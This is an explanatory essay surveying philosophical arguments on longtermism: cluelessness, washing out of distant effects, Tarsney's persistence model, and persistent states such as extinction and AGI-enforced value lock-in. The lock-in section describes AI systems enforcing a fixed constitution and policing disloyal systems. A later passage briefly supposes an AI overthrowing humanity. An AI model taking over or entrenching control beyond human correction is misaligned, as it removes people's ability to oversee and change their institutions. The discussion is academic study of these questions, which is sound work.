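The third winning essay defends a version of bracketing, the idea that we should base decisions only on the consequences we are not clueless about. In this version, one act is preferable to another if it is better for someone and we have no grounds to call it worse for anyone. A judge doubted that this would guide many choices, because a donation to the Against Malaria Foundation, for example, is probably good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

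Other entries reach similar conclusions by different routes. *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument* holds that an effect we cannot anticipate gives us no more reason to act than an event we cannot influence. *Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* begins with the effects for which we have evidence, such as a child's survival. DiGiovanni objects that effects can be grouped in many ways. A reader of that essay pointed out that bednets look good if we group the saved children together and set all animals aside as too uncertain, but bad if we group together the animals those children will eat and set everything else aside. The essay's best defence is that evidence for the effect on children comes from measured deaths, whereas nobody has measured how many extra animals suffer. But that is a difference of degree, and the second grouping also has some basis.

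*The Learning Trap* argues that policies for choosing among acts may be comparable even if the acts themselves are not. In its simulation, an agent that picks freely among incomparable options learns from acting and narrows them from eleven to one, while an agent that always keeps to the default never learns and stays clueless. *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* likewise asks why learning should work in many other fields but fail for impartial altruism. The likely reason is that a donor to bednets gets feedback on child deaths but none on the next thousand years.

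A reader of DiGiovanni's summary asked why cluelessness should change what people do. If it is true, the reader argued, no act is better than another, so people may as well carry on with whatever looked best before. DiGiovanni replies that they would then be doing the same thing without their original reason for doing it. He adds that people who reject the argument still need to know which premise they reject. Someone who thinks we should always form a best guess has to include every consideration she can find, however strange or remote. Someone who thinks we may set aside the effects we are clueless about should arguably turn to near-term causes.

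## The view that distant effects are too faint to guide choices

A donor can use expected value and still choose near-term causes. She counts the distant effects of each option but finds that they add less expected value than the near-term effects. If this is usually the case, the size of the far future matters little to what anyone should do now.

### Thorstad's case for a narrow longtermism

In *The scope of longtermism*, the philosopher David Thorstad asks how often an option is best because its long-term benefits exceed any short-term benefit of the alternatives. He thinks this happens, but far less often than many longtermists suppose, and he gives three reasons.

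One is what he calls rapid diminution: the larger a long-term effect would be, the less likely it is, and the probability may fall so fast that the largest effects add almost nothing. A pair of sums by another philosopher, Eric Schwitzgebel, in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, shows how much depends on the speed of the fall. Someone gives $100,000 to a longtermist fund. If the gift has a one in a trillion chance of leading to a trillion extra happy lives, a one in ten trillion chance of leading to ten trillion, and so on, then each possibility adds one expected life. With a ceiling of 10^50 lives, the gift is worth 39. Now start instead from a one in ten quadrillion chance of a trillion lives, and let each tenfold increase in the number of lives make the outcome twenty times less likely. The gift is then worth

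$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{20{,}000} + \frac{1}{40{,}000} + \dots = \frac{1}{5{,}000}$$

of a life, and removing the ceiling makes no difference.

Thorstad thinks most acts resemble the second gift. He cites economists who have looked for lasting effects of past events and often failed to find them. American aircraft bombed some parts of Japan and Vietnam far more heavily than others, yet half a century later the most and least affected areas did not differ significantly in population, poverty or consumption. Hiroshima and Nagasaki had regained their pre-war populations by the mid-1950s. A few effects seem to have lasted for centuries, such as lower social trust in the parts of Africa that the slave trade hit hardest. But other researchers dispute many of these findings, and most of the events that seem to have had lasting effects also had enormous immediate ones.

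The studies of bombing support him less than they seem to. A city that regains its old population may still be ten years behind where it would have been. And comparing bombed districts with spared ones can't reveal an effect that the whole country shares, which is the kind a longtermist would care about most. Still, such damage can disappear surprisingly quickly.

Thorstad's second reason, washing out, is a version of the reply that an act's good and bad distant effects cancel in expectation. He extends it to acts whose distant effects people have some evidence about, because weak evidence should move them only slightly from even odds. He borrows a model from the economists Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, in which a person starts with expectations that are symmetrical around zero and then receives a forecast that contains random error. She should multiply the forecast by

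$$D = \frac{1}{1 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2/\sigma_U^2},$$

where σ_ε² is the variance of the forecast's error and σ_U² is the variance of the values she thought possible beforehand. If the first is 99 times the second, D is 0.01, and a forecast of 1,000 lives saved justifies an expectation of only 10.

A longtermist can use the same formula. D depends on the ratio of the two variances, so D doesn't fall at all if the stakes grow with time as fast as the errors do. Even when D does fall, a forecast of a million lives cut to a hundredth is still 10,000 lives. The formula gives a reason for modesty about distant effects, but whether they matter depends on how large they were to begin with.

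The third reason, option unawareness, concerns acts that nobody has thought of rather than outcomes. There may be seventeen children somewhere whose treatment against blindness, each on a particular day, would change history for the better. But a donor with $5,000 chooses among half a dozen charities, not all physically possible uses of her money, and it would be remarkably lucky if one of those charities were the exceptional option.

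### Effects that shrink and effects that nobody can predict

Rapid diminution and washing out both lead to a small expected value, but they are quite different for a planner. If a bombed city recovers completely, no damage remains to foresee. By contrast, Thorstad has no doubt that Rome's destruction of Carthage in 146 BC changed the course of Western civilisation, but says it is still very hard to tell whether it did so for good or ill.

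A planner can ignore the distant effects of her choices if she learns that they will shrink, but if she learns only that they are unpredictable, she has a reason to look for evidence about their direction, because a slight tilt in the odds would matter a great deal. If an act will either save a million lives or end a million, moving the odds from 50:50 to 51:49 in favor of saving them adds 20,000 lives to its expected value.

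Large, unpredictable effects also reopen the dispute about cluelessness. They cancel out only if the evidence makes good and bad effects about equally likely, and Thorstad concedes that complete symmetry may be the wrong assumption in cases like Greaves's bednets, where there are real reasons to expect either. Effects that shrink avoid this problem, because a donor who can't say whether an effect is slightly good or slightly bad can safely ignore it, whatever rule she follows for imprecise probabilities.

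### The asteroid exception

Thorstad accepts that longtermism may have been true of at least one decision, which was whether the US Congress should fund the Space Guard Survey in the 1990s. This group of projects cost $70 million and has since mapped about 95 per cent of the near-Earth asteroids more than a kilometre across. His three reasons have little force here because extinction would be permanent, astronomers have a good record of predicting orbits, and Congress already knew of a workable option.

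His estimate of the survey's value assumes that an asteroid of this size hits the Earth about once in 6,000 centuries, that an unforeseen impact would have a one in a million chance of causing extinction, and that at least 10^13 people may live in the future. He arrives at a cost of about $7 per expected future life, compared with several thousand dollars for the best short-term charities. But multiplying all of these inputs together for a single century gives

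$$10^{13} \times \frac{1}{6{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10^{6}} \approx 1{,}700 \text{ lives},$$

or about $42,000 each. The $7 figure follows only if one leaves out the chance of an impact. The survey still wins easily on higher estimates of the future population, some of which run to 10^55, but on the lowest it loses to the charities. Even the friendliest case for longtermism therefore depends on how big the future is likely to be.

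The exception may also extend to many ordinary choices. Almost anyone could buy a cheaper breakfast cereal and give the savings to an organisation that works to prevent extinction. If that work were ten or twenty orders of magnitude better than the alternatives, distant effects would apparently decide even what people should eat. Thorstad, who discusses this example, doubts that the work is so valuable, because if the risk of extinction is high, people who survive one catastrophe will probably die in another, and if it is low, there is little to prevent. He adds that such work can backfire, and mentions the $30 million or more that effective altruists put into OpenAI in the hope of making the industry more careful. In a talk on the paper, though, he granted that longtermism probably holds for a philanthropist who is free to support any cause.

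That concession matters because a philanthropist of this kind is the person longtermists most want to persuade. The remaining dispute is largely about quantities, above all how long a benefit would last before something else wiped it out.

### Schwitzgebel's washout argument

Schwitzgebel argues against giving any weight to effects a billion or more years away. He gives three arguments that nobody can justifiably believe that an act available today will have more than a negligible good influence that far ahead.

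In one cosmology, the universe lasts forever and new galaxies occasionally form by chance, so almost every act has infinitely many good effects and infinitely many bad ones. The sum of these effects is undefined, even for someone who gives this cosmology only a 0.1 per cent chance, because 0.1 per cent of an undefined quantity is also undefined. A longtermist can avoid the problem by counting effects only until the universe runs out of usable energy, on the grounds that anything later is sheer guesswork. Schwitzgebel finds this reasonable but points out that ignorance may then justify stopping much earlier. Anyone who adds up all the consequences of buying a bednet also needs a stopping point, so the problem is not specific to longtermists.

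Schwitzgebel's argument from cluelessness relies on how easy it is to make up a case for the opposite of what longtermists recommend. Suppose humanity faces a 2 per cent risk of extinction per century. Its chance of lasting 10,000 years is then 0.98^100, or 13.3 per cent. A nuclear war now might have a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone but, if it didn't, frighten the survivors into reducing the risk to 1.9 per cent per century. The chance of lasting 10,000 years would then be 0.95 × 0.981^100, or 14.0 per cent. Schwitzgebel is not recommending nuclear war. He thinks that people are drawn to whichever of these stories they want to believe, and have no good way to compare them over a billion years.

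The last argument is that effects shrink over time. For a gift made today to produce extra lives in a billion years, an unbroken chain of events has to connect the two, and none of the links can be something that would have happened anyway. If the chain has a 50 per cent chance of breaking in any century, its chance of lasting a billion years is less than one in 10^1,000,000. Schwitzgebel also considers a much more hopeful case, in which people survive a dangerous period of 10,000 years and the chance of a break then drops to 1 per cent per million years. At that rate, the chain's chance of lasting a billion years is still only 0.99^1000, or about 0.004 per cent.

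No realistic future is valuable enough to make up for odds of one in 10^1,000,000. But a 0.004 per cent chance reduces a gift's expected value by a factor of only about 23,000, and longtermists think the future could be larger than the present by far more than that. So the argument depends on how often chains break, and Schwitzgebel says he isn't committed to particular odds.

He also allows for planning over a thousand years. He writes that a nuclear war would plausibly be bad over that period, and that people should probably make some humble guesses about what else would be. He thinks distant effects stop deserving any weight somewhere between a thousand and a billion years out.

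### Tarsney's test

Tarsney makes the rate of breaking a variable and works out how high it can go before the near-term option wins. He considers strategies that try to put the world into a better state and keep it there. Their value depends on four factors:

- importance, or how much better that state is than the alternative;
- tractability, or how far people can raise the chance of reaching it;
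- persistence, or how long the world stays in it once there;
- the persistence of the alternative, or how long the world would otherwise have stayed out of it.

People easily overlook the last of these. If a campaign wins a right that people would have won forty years later anyway, it makes only forty years' difference, even if the right lasts forever.

Tarsney compares two ways of spending $1 million. The near-term option is a public health programme that gives people 10,000 quality-adjusted life years, each equal to a year of life in full health. He derives the figure from vitamin A supplements, which at $3,000 per life would save about 333 people, each with 30 good years ahead. The long-term option is research on new pathogens, which slightly raises the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. The far future starts after that, in 3022, and he counts only the research's benefits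 from then on.

To estimate how much the research helps, Tarsney assumes that if everyone alive worked on nothing but survival for the next thousand years, they could raise the chance of success by one percentage point. A million dollars buys about 20,000 hours of work, which is two trillionths of the total, so it would raise the chance by 2 × 10^−14. Tarsney considers this assumption far too pessimistic, because the first people to work on a problem usually achieve more than the last, but he chose it, like most of his inputs, to be unfavorable to longtermism.

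Something may cancel the benefit after 3022. A later catastrophe could destroy the civilisation that the research saved. Or, if humanity had died out, another intelligent species could have evolved on Earth or arrived from elsewhere and taken its place. Tarsney calls such events nullifying, because after one occurs it makes no difference whether humanity survived until 3022. If nullifying events occur at an average rate of *r* per year, the chance that none has happened after *t* years is e^(−rt). The rate *r* works like the discount rate economists apply to future money, except that it reflects the yearly chance of losing the benefit rather than a preference for having things sooner.

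In the simpler of his two models, people never leave the Solar System and civilisation produces the same value each year. The expected value of the research is

$$EV = p\,v\int_0^{T} e^{-rt}\,dt = \frac{p\,v}{r}\left(1 - e^{-rT}\right).$$

Here *p* is the change in the probability of survival, *v* is the value of civilisation per year, and *T* is when the Earth becomes uninhabitable, 500 million years after 3022. Tarsney sets *v* at six billion quality-adjusted life years, roughly today's level. Multiplying *p* by *v* gives 0.00012 life years for each year that the benefit lasts, so it has to last about 83 million years on average to match the health programme. *r* must therefore be below about 0.000000012. Even if nothing ever nullified the benefit, the research would be worth only six times as much as the health programme.

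The second model adds the settlement of space. Starting in 3022, people spread out from the Earth in all directions at a tenth of the speed of light, and each star they reach supports 300 million people. For each future year until the last stars burn out, the formula adds the value produced on Earth to the value produced around all the stars settled by then, and multiplies the total by *p* and by e^(−rt). It then sums the results. The number of settled stars grows with the cube of time, because a sphere with twice the radius has eight times the volume. With Tarsney's figure for the average density of stars in the Milky Way, people would have settled about 90 stars after 1,000 years and 90,000 after 10,000. Beyond the Milky Way, stars are much scarcer and growth slows. In this model, the research has the higher expected value if *r* is below about 0.000135 a year.

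More generous inputs change the first result greatly. If $1 million raises the chance of survival by one in ten billion, and a civilisation confined to the Solar System eventually produces a hundred times as much value as today's, the research is the better option even without space settlement, as long as *r* is below about 0.006.

### What the thresholds mean

The table translates the three thresholds into the chance that a benefit still exists a given time after 3022.

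| Threshold for *r*, per year | Average time to a nullifying event | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 100,000 years |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.006 (Solar System only, generous inputs) | 170 years | 0.25% | about 10^−261 |
| 0.000135 (space settlement) | 7,400 years | 87% | about 1 in 730,000 |
| 0.000000012 (Solar System only) | 83 million years | 99.999% | 99.9% |

At the middle rate, practically no benefit lasts 100,000 years, yet the research still matches the health programme because the number of settled stars rises faster than the chance of survival falls for some 22,000 years. In this model, 99 per cent of the expected value arrives within about 74,000 years. A longtermist who accepts it therefore hardly needs effects a billion years away, so Schwitzgebel's argument could be entirely right without undermining her case. But in the model without space settlement, and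 with Tarsney's cautious inputs, she needs a benefit that lasts tens of millions of years.

One of Schwitzgebel's two guesses about breaking chains, a 50 per cent chance per century, corresponds to a rate of about 0.007 a year, which is too high for the research to be the better choice at any of the three thresholds. The other, a 1 per cent chance per million years, corresponds to about 0.00000001 a year, which is low enough at all three.

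Estimates of the present danger don't settle the matter either. The most pessimistic academic estimate Tarsney found is the astronomer Martin Rees's 50 per cent chance that humanity won't survive the century, which again means a rate of about 0.007. Other estimates generally imply at least 0.0001. In the space-settlement model, the research loses by a factor of about half a million if the far future is as dangerous as Rees thought the present was, and wins by a factor of three if the rate is 0.0001. We also don't know whether the present rate will continue. Tarsney keeps *r* constant partly for simplicity, but Thornley points out that this still allows the danger to fall during the next thousand years, before the model begins. After that it might fall further as people spread to other stars, or rise as they invent new weapons.

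The value of *p* is almost as uncertain. Tarsney cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours that $100 billion could reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. That would make *p* for $1 million about 10^−7, five million times Tarsney's own figure. Tarsney also allows that *p* could be lower than he assumed, for example if the world is so chaotic that people can hardly predict the effects of their acts even over decades.

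### Why uncertainty about the rate favours the long-term option

When someone is unsure about *r*, the expected value of the research is the average of its values at the different possible rates. The low rates contribute most of that average, so it would be a mistake to use a middling figure for *r* instead.

A planner might think *r* is equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.00001. With space settlement, the research is worth about 0.0003 times as much as the health programme at the higher rate and about 33,000 times as much at the lower, so its expected value is about 16,600 times the health programme's. If she instead averaged the two rates first and used 0.0005, she would put the research at half a per cent of the health programme's value. The gap is so large because, over much of the range, making *r* ten times smaller makes the research about 10,000 times more valuable, since the benefit lasts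 ten times as long and people have time to settle a thousand times as many stars.

The planner's effective discount rate also gets closer to the lowest rate she considers possible as she looks further ahead. With those two rates, a benefit has a 45 per cent chance of lasting 10,000 years, and nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that *r* is 0.00001. If the benefit did last that long, this would be strong evidence that the lower rate was the true one.

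Tarsney uses this to show how little confidence a longtermist needs. He assigns a probability of one in a thousand to people settling space and, if they do, one in a thousand to a rate of one in a million or less. He otherwise keeps his cautious inputs and a rate of 0.001 in the Solar System. The research comes out about 47 times as valuable as the health programme. When he adds a one in a million chance that people will surround stars with computers running simulated minds, enough for the equivalent of 10^25 happy lives per star, the ratio rises to more than a hundred billion.

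### Tiny probabilities of vast payoffs

Nearly all of that last figure comes from a future in which people settle space, live very safely and build the computers. Tarsney's minimum probability for this combination is one in a trillion. The $1 million also has to be what saves humanity, which has a probability of 2 × 10^−14. The grant therefore has about two chances in 10^26 of doing the good that makes it look so much better than saving 333 people.

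Some philosophers think that expected value is a bad guide in such cases and that following it is fanatical. Tarsney suggests measuring the problem by leaving out the best and worst outcomes of each option, starting with the most extreme, and finding how much probability must be left out before the ranking changes. On pessimistic assumptions, ignoring outcomes with a total probability of about 10^−18 could put the health programme first. On optimistic assumptions, in which *p* is 10^−7 and each of the other favourable assumptions is more likely than not, the total ignored might have to be 10^−8 or more.

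The two small probabilities have different sources. The figure of 2 × 10^−14 is tiny mostly because the grant is tiny. On Tarsney's assumption, humanity's combined efforts would raise the chance of survival by a full percentage point, and each grant contributes a little to that, much as one vote contributes to an election. Few people would call such a contribution fanatical. But the one in a trillion is the chance that the universe allows safe, star-spanning civilisations, and pooling the grants doesn't raise it.

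Those probabilities are also hard to estimate from evidence. An anonymous reviewer of Tarsney's paper suggested that the chance of the star-sized computers might be as low as 10^−1000, which would make their contribution to the sum negligible. Tarsney thought this overconfident but admitted that he could not show it from the evidence. The result of 47 times the health programme would still hold, because it requires only ordinary human settlements and a low rate of catastrophe, but it also depends on a one in a million assumption.

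Rules that let a planner ignore very small probabilities have awkward results. A driver who ignored any probability below one in a million would not bother with a seat belt on a short trip. Wilkinson, in *How to neglect the long term*, warns more generally that arguments which reject longtermism on moral grounds, whatever the facts, may also lead to implausible conclusions. Tarsney has his own rule for when people may ignore small chances, under which he considers the choice between the research and the health programme borderline.

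He concludes that the difficulty of making lasting improvements is a serious but not fatal problem for longtermism. For someone who always maximises expected value, the case for the long-term option looks robust. To favour that option, someone who won't stake much on tiny probabilities has to believe that the favourable assumptions are reasonably likely. The model can't show whether they are, because it takes them as inputs.

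### What the model assumes away

Tarsney gives every possibility a single precise probability, but notes that longtermism may fare worse for people who use imprecise ones. If the evidence allows *p* to be anything from −2 × 10^−14 to 2 × 10^−14, then with space settlement and a rate of one in a million, the value of the research runs from minus 47 million to plus 47 million times that of the health programme. The maximality rule then ranks neither option above the other. The vast stakes that favour the long-term option when probabilities are precise don't help it here, because a larger future only widens the range.

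The model also leaves out harms that nobody has thought of. Since *p* is the difference between two probabilities, it can be negative, but Tarsney assumes that a donor would consider the research only if she judged *p* to be positive. A careful donor can allow for familiar dangers, such as the chance that research on pathogens might teach someone how to make one. If DiGiovanni is right about unawareness, the donor can't allow for dangers she hasn't thought of, and so may have no grounds for judging *p* to be positive. Nullifying events don't cover this possibility, because they can only end a benefit, not turn it into a harm.

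Finally, survival has to be good for as long as it lasts. Tarsney raises the worry that a civilisation might survive for millions of years while drifting between good and bad forms of government or morality, so that the expected value of preserving it is close to zero. He doubts this, because it is improbable that the good and bad periods would balance almost exactly. But that is no reason to think the value is positive rather than negative, and if it were negative, the research would be worse the longer its effects persisted.

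## The view that some lasting outcomes can be foreseen

Suppose a marker starts at 5 on a line numbered from 0 to 10 and each year moves one step up or down at random. If it stops for good when it reaches either end, it is equally likely to finish at 0 or at 10. Someone who pushes it from 5 to 6 at the start raises its chance of finishing at 10 from 50 to 60 per cent, even though she can't predict any of its moves. If the marker turned back at the ends instead of stopping, her push would make almost no difference to its average position a century later.

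Many longtermists think that history has a few possible states that would last once reached. They accept that nobody can trace all the consequences of an act, but reply that nobody needs to if the act changes the odds of reaching one of these states.

### Persistent states

Greaves and MacAskill set out the argument in a 2021 paper, a later version of which appears in *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025). They picture history as a path through the space of all the conditions the world could be in at a single moment. A persistent state is a region of that space where the world can be expected to stay for an extremely long time once it enters. An act's effects don't wash out if there are at least two such regions, one is much better than the other, the world may soon settle into one of them, and the act changes how likely it is to settle into one rather than the other.

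An action can have lasting influence without producing a persistent state. Tarsney imagines a society whose moral values drift at random, like a marker on a line with no ends. Moving the values one step in the right direction improves their expected position by one step at every later date, even though nothing holds them there. But he thinks most plausible strategies for improving the far future aim at a lasting state.

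### Extinction as the standard example

Human extinction is the clearest case because nobody would be left to reverse it. To think it worth preventing, a planner has to believe that a future with people would be good on average, but she doesn't need to know what those people will invent or how they will govern themselves. The example fits the definition a little loosely, since humanity already exists and the open question is whether it will survive the dangers of the near future.

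A planner who knows that extinction would be permanent must still estimate how much her money would reduce the risk. For pandemics, Greaves and MacAskill start from an extinction risk of about 1 in 22,000 over the next century, the average of two published estimates. They assume that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut that risk by 1%, so $100 lowers the chance of extinction by about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The table gives their results, in expected lives saved, for three possible sizes of the future population. The smallest assumes that people stay on Earth and last about a million years. Spending $100 on bednets saves about 0.025 lives in the near term.

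| Use of $100 | 10¹⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10²⁴ future lives |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Health systems, against pandemics | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |

If the future is small, only AI safety spending does more good per dollar than bednets, and Greaves and MacAskill say there is no hard quantitative evidence for its cost-effectiveness. They judge that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is at least 0.1 per cent, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least a hundredth of that risk. The asteroid figures are the best supported but show the least good per dollar.

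MacAskill has since argued that extinction is less special than longtermists tend to assume. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI, he puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation on Earth at more than 50 per cent, provided most other mammals survived. If no species did, he thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would settle this part of the cosmos. If both chances are exactly one half, our region stays empty in only a quarter of cases. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives here, and its value would fall by about 75 per cent if the replacements were as good as we are. If they were much better, preventing extinction could even be harmful. This hardly matters for a plan that looks only a few thousand years ahead, because a new intelligent species would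 probably take millions of years to evolve.

Other losses may also last. In *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?*, Alexandrie and Eden (2025) answer "not in standard population models". One possible reason is that if each generation replaces itself, whatever its size, people who die young today leave a gap in every later generation. If families instead grow to fill the space available, the gap closes.

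### How AGI could hold values fixed

Extinction lasts because it removes everyone who could reverse it. A set of values or a form of government, however, has to survive people who want to change it, and so far none has done so for more than a small part of human history. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century ever, admitted in *Weak point in "most important century"*, published on Cold Takes, that his treatment of lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy".

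Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) make a more careful argument in *AGI and lock-in*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. They argue that AGI would make it technologically feasible to preserve detailed descriptions of many different values, and to build institutions that would pursue those values for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions, though they do not claim that anyone will do this.

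The first step is to store the values without error. People have always lost information by copying it imperfectly, but computers can compare digital copies and repair them. Suppose each bit in a file has a one in 1,000 chance of flipping in any year. A single copy of a trillion-bit file would contain about a billion errors after one year. Now keep 21 copies, compare them every year, and reset each bit to the value that most of the copies have. The file loses a bit only if at least 11 copies of that bit flip in the same year, which has a probability of about

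$$\binom{21}{11} \times \left(\frac{1}{1{,}000}\right)^{11} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-28}.$$

The chance of any uncorrected error in the file over a million years is about one in three billion. The calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, so their keepers have to store them far apart and stop anyone from altering them all at once.

The meaning of a text can change even if its words are perfectly preserved. The American constitution has forbidden "cruel and unusual punishments" in the same words since 1791, but judges have changed their minds about which punishments those are. The second step is therefore to preserve an interpreter along with the text. In MacAskill's version of the argument, engineers build an AGI that understands a constitution and whose goal is to enforce it, and they store copies of that AGI too. Whenever later systems might have drifted, someone reloads the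 original to check them, as though Americans could consult Madison and Hamilton instead of the Supreme Court.

This step needs much stronger assumptions than the first. Engineers must be able to give an AGI exactly the goal they intend, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably. The original must also judge situations that nobody imagined when it was built. If it has to learn a lot to understand them, its own goals may shift, but if it learns little, it may approve a successor it doesn't understand. In a discussion under *The control problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one participant objects that people who appeal to error-correcting codes credit them with a "magical quality". Checking that two files are identical doesn't establish that two decisions follow the same principle. Finnveden and colleagues consider restricting the kinds of reasoning the systems may do, and in the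 extreme case forbidding any that might change their values. A society that did this might be unable to answer new moral questions raised by its own technology.

The third step is enforcement. Dictators have always depended on soldiers and police who might refuse an order. In the scenario, AI systems loyal to the constitution replace these soldiers and police, and watch for anyone trying to build disloyal systems. This requires either a single dominant power or a treaty whose members can inspect one another's machines. It also requires that no outsider is strong enough to interfere.

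To give an institution a 90 per cent chance of lasting a million years, these steps together have to keep its risk of failure to about one in ten million a year. For a thousand years, a risk of one in 10,000 a year is low enough. Someone who doubts the argument over millions of years might therefore still accept it for most thousand-year plans.

### Path-dependence without a fixed regime

MacAskill's 2025 essay is about a looser kind of permanence. He looks for effects that could easily not have happened, that will last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that should change how valuable we expect the distant future to be. A government could have such an effect even if it changes completely over the centuries, provided its character today strongly influences what replaces it.

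Critics point out that almost nothing in history has lasted in this way. MacAskill answers that a roulette ball is also unpredictable until it settles into a slot. He thinks several causes of past upheaval may soon disappear. Rulers die, but if Stalin could have uploaded his mind to a computer, he might have lived indefinitely and filled the Politburo and the police with copies of himself. Children grow up to disagree with their parents, but people who design their successors could choose what those successors want. New inventions upset the balance of power, but a society might one day have made all the important ones. If star systems are much easier to defend than to conquer, whoever settles them first could keep them.

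A regime might not need any of this technology at the start. MacAskill describes rulers who are very likely to keep power for 10 years and use that time to secure the next 20, then use those 20 to secure the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Its success depends on whether power becomes safer with each term. If the chance of losing power is 10 per cent in the first term and halves each term after that, the rulers have about an 81 per cent chance of keeping it forever. If the chance stays at 10 per cent per term, they have only a 48 per cent chance of lasting seven terms, or 1,270 years, and will lose power eventually.

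MacAskill estimates that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through changes other than extinction or AI takeover. He gives this as his own view, not as the result of a calculation. He also questions the consistency of some longtermists, who think that people can predictably influence whether civilisation survives but not how good it will be. An AI that overthrew humanity would probably build its own civilisation, so anyone who thinks a takeover would be bad in the long run has already compared how good two civilisations would be.

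People who can rewrite their own values might choose ones that they then want to keep. MacAskill's example is someone who chooses to want to obey a religious teacher and also to want to keep that desire. A reader replying to a summary of the essay *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better other than preventing the risk of extinction?* objected that self-modification and designed beings would make the future less stable. People who can rewrite their values can indeed change them faster, but if they keep experimenting, they may sooner or later adopt a value of this kind and stop. Nobody knows how often this would happen.

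### Evidence from history

Economists have looked for events whose effects have lasted for centuries. One of the best-known studies is Melissa Dell's *The Persistent Effects of Peru's Mining Mita* (2010). From 1573 to 1812, the Spanish forced villages in one region to send a seventh of their adult men to work in silver and mercury mines. Dell compared districts just inside the region's boundary with those just outside, along a stretch where the land and people on both sides had been similar. Households inside the boundary now consume about 25 per cent less, and the share of children with stunted growth is about six percentage points higher.

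*Persecution Perpetuated* (2012), by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, covers a longer period. When plague reached Germany in 1348, people in many towns, but not all, blamed the Jews and murdered them. Voigtländer and Voth found that attacks on Jews in the 1920s were about six times as likely in the towns with medieval massacres, although such attacks were rare, so the comparison depends on few cases. The link was weaker in cities with a lot of trade or immigration, which fits MacAskill's view that outsiders and competition are among the things that stop values from lasting.

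Morgan Kelly, an economic historian, doubts much of this literature. In *The Standard Errors of Persistence* (2019) he points out that neighbouring places tend to resemble each other in almost everything, including climate, religion and income. Data on 100 towns in ten tight clusters may therefore provide little more information than data on ten towns. If a researcher treats the 100 towns as independent, her standard error will be too small by a factor of about √10, or 3.2. A result that seems to be four standard errors from zero, which chance would produce about once in 16,000 tries, is then only about 1.3 standard errors away, which chance would produce about once in five.

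Kelly tested this by generating maps of random noise in which nearby points had similar values. In 27 persistence studies from leading journals, he then replaced the historical variable with noise. In most of them, the noise often explained the modern differences better than the real variable did. When he instead replaced the modern outcome with noise, the historical variable could still appear to explain the noise with high statistical significance.

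His results show that the usual tests can't distinguish a real effect of the past from a coincidence of geography, so the past may still have had an effect in those places. Dell's design is less vulnerable to this problem than most because she compares neighbours, but it still assumes that the two sides of the boundary were alike in everything else that matters.

Even the findings that survive such criticism show only that some effects lasted, which doesn't mean anyone could have foreseen them. A Spanish official in 1573 might have guessed that forced labour would leave a region poor, but he would hardly have guessed one of the reasons Dell gives, which is that the system kept out large landowners, who elsewhere later secured roads that helped their districts to trade. Tarsney finds it hard to name anyone who correctly predicted the effects of their own acts even centuries ahead, with the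 possible exception of people who founded dynasties or family fortunes. MacAskill suggests the American founders may turn out to be another exception. Their constitution has kept some of their values influential for more than 200 years, and those values might last far longer if the United States led the way to superintelligent AI. But the founders could not have foreseen that development.

### Whether a lasting state is a good one

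MacAskill is optimistic about the future partly because people sometimes do good things just because they are good, but rarely do bad things just because they are bad. Persson and Savulescu (2024) discuss this argument in *Bioethics*. It counts against a future devoted to cruelty for its own sake, but people have often caused great harm in pursuit of other things, as slave owners did mostly for cheap sugar and cotton.

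Greaves and MacAskill reply that their case doesn't require the future to be good. If civilisation will last either way, making it less bad is worthwhile even if it would have been better had it never existed. This reply also works for people who think that extinction, however regrettable, wrongs nobody because the people who would have lived never exist. But it requires more foresight from a planner, since she has to compare two civilisations rather than one civilisation with none.

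Some lasting outcomes are easy to compare. A permanent regime that tortures its subjects is worse than one that leaves them alone, and MacAskill thinks the people most likely to become dictators are also unusually likely to be sadists or psychopaths. Deciding which constitution ought to last for a thousand years is much harder. The medieval longtermists whom Greaves and MacAskill imagine might have made the persecution of heretics permanent if they had been able to lock in their values.

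### Discoveries that could end a lock-in

If nobody can predict future knowledge, nobody can rule out a discovery that overturns a regime, such as a weapon that defeats its defences or an argument that persuades its guardians to give up.

MacAskill replies that discoveries will run out. A society at "technological maturity" has made every important discovery, and surprises should become less frequent well before then. But nobody can be sure of having reached that point, as Michelson's mistake about physics in 1894 showed. A regime could instead ban research that might threaten it, which would produce the static society in which even Deutsch thinks long-range predictions are possible. But the ban would also keep its rulers from learning about dangers they had not thought of.

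The definition of lock-in allows for some of this doubt, because it requires only that uncertainty about the long run falls substantially. A planner can judge that an AI-enforced tyranny would probably last for centuries and want to prevent it. She has less reason to be confident that it would last a million years, because the regime would have to prevent or survive every discovery that could end it in that time.

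### Escaping one lasting state by entering another

An attempt to avoid extinction may itself make something else permanent. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), governments face terrorists who could kill everyone with engineered diseases. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero, but its authoritarian controls would make civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times. If the future is worth 100 without the world government and zero after extinction, the change in expected value is

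$$(1.00 - 0.99) \times 100 + 1.00 \times (95 - 100) = -4.$$

The first term is the gain from a better chance of survival, and the second is the loss from a worse society. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord makes comparisons of this kind by plotting the value of humanity at each moment as a curve and measuring an act's effect by the area between the curve with the act and the curve without it. By this measure, a small drop in value that lasts as long as civilisation does can be a larger loss than a small chance of losing everything.

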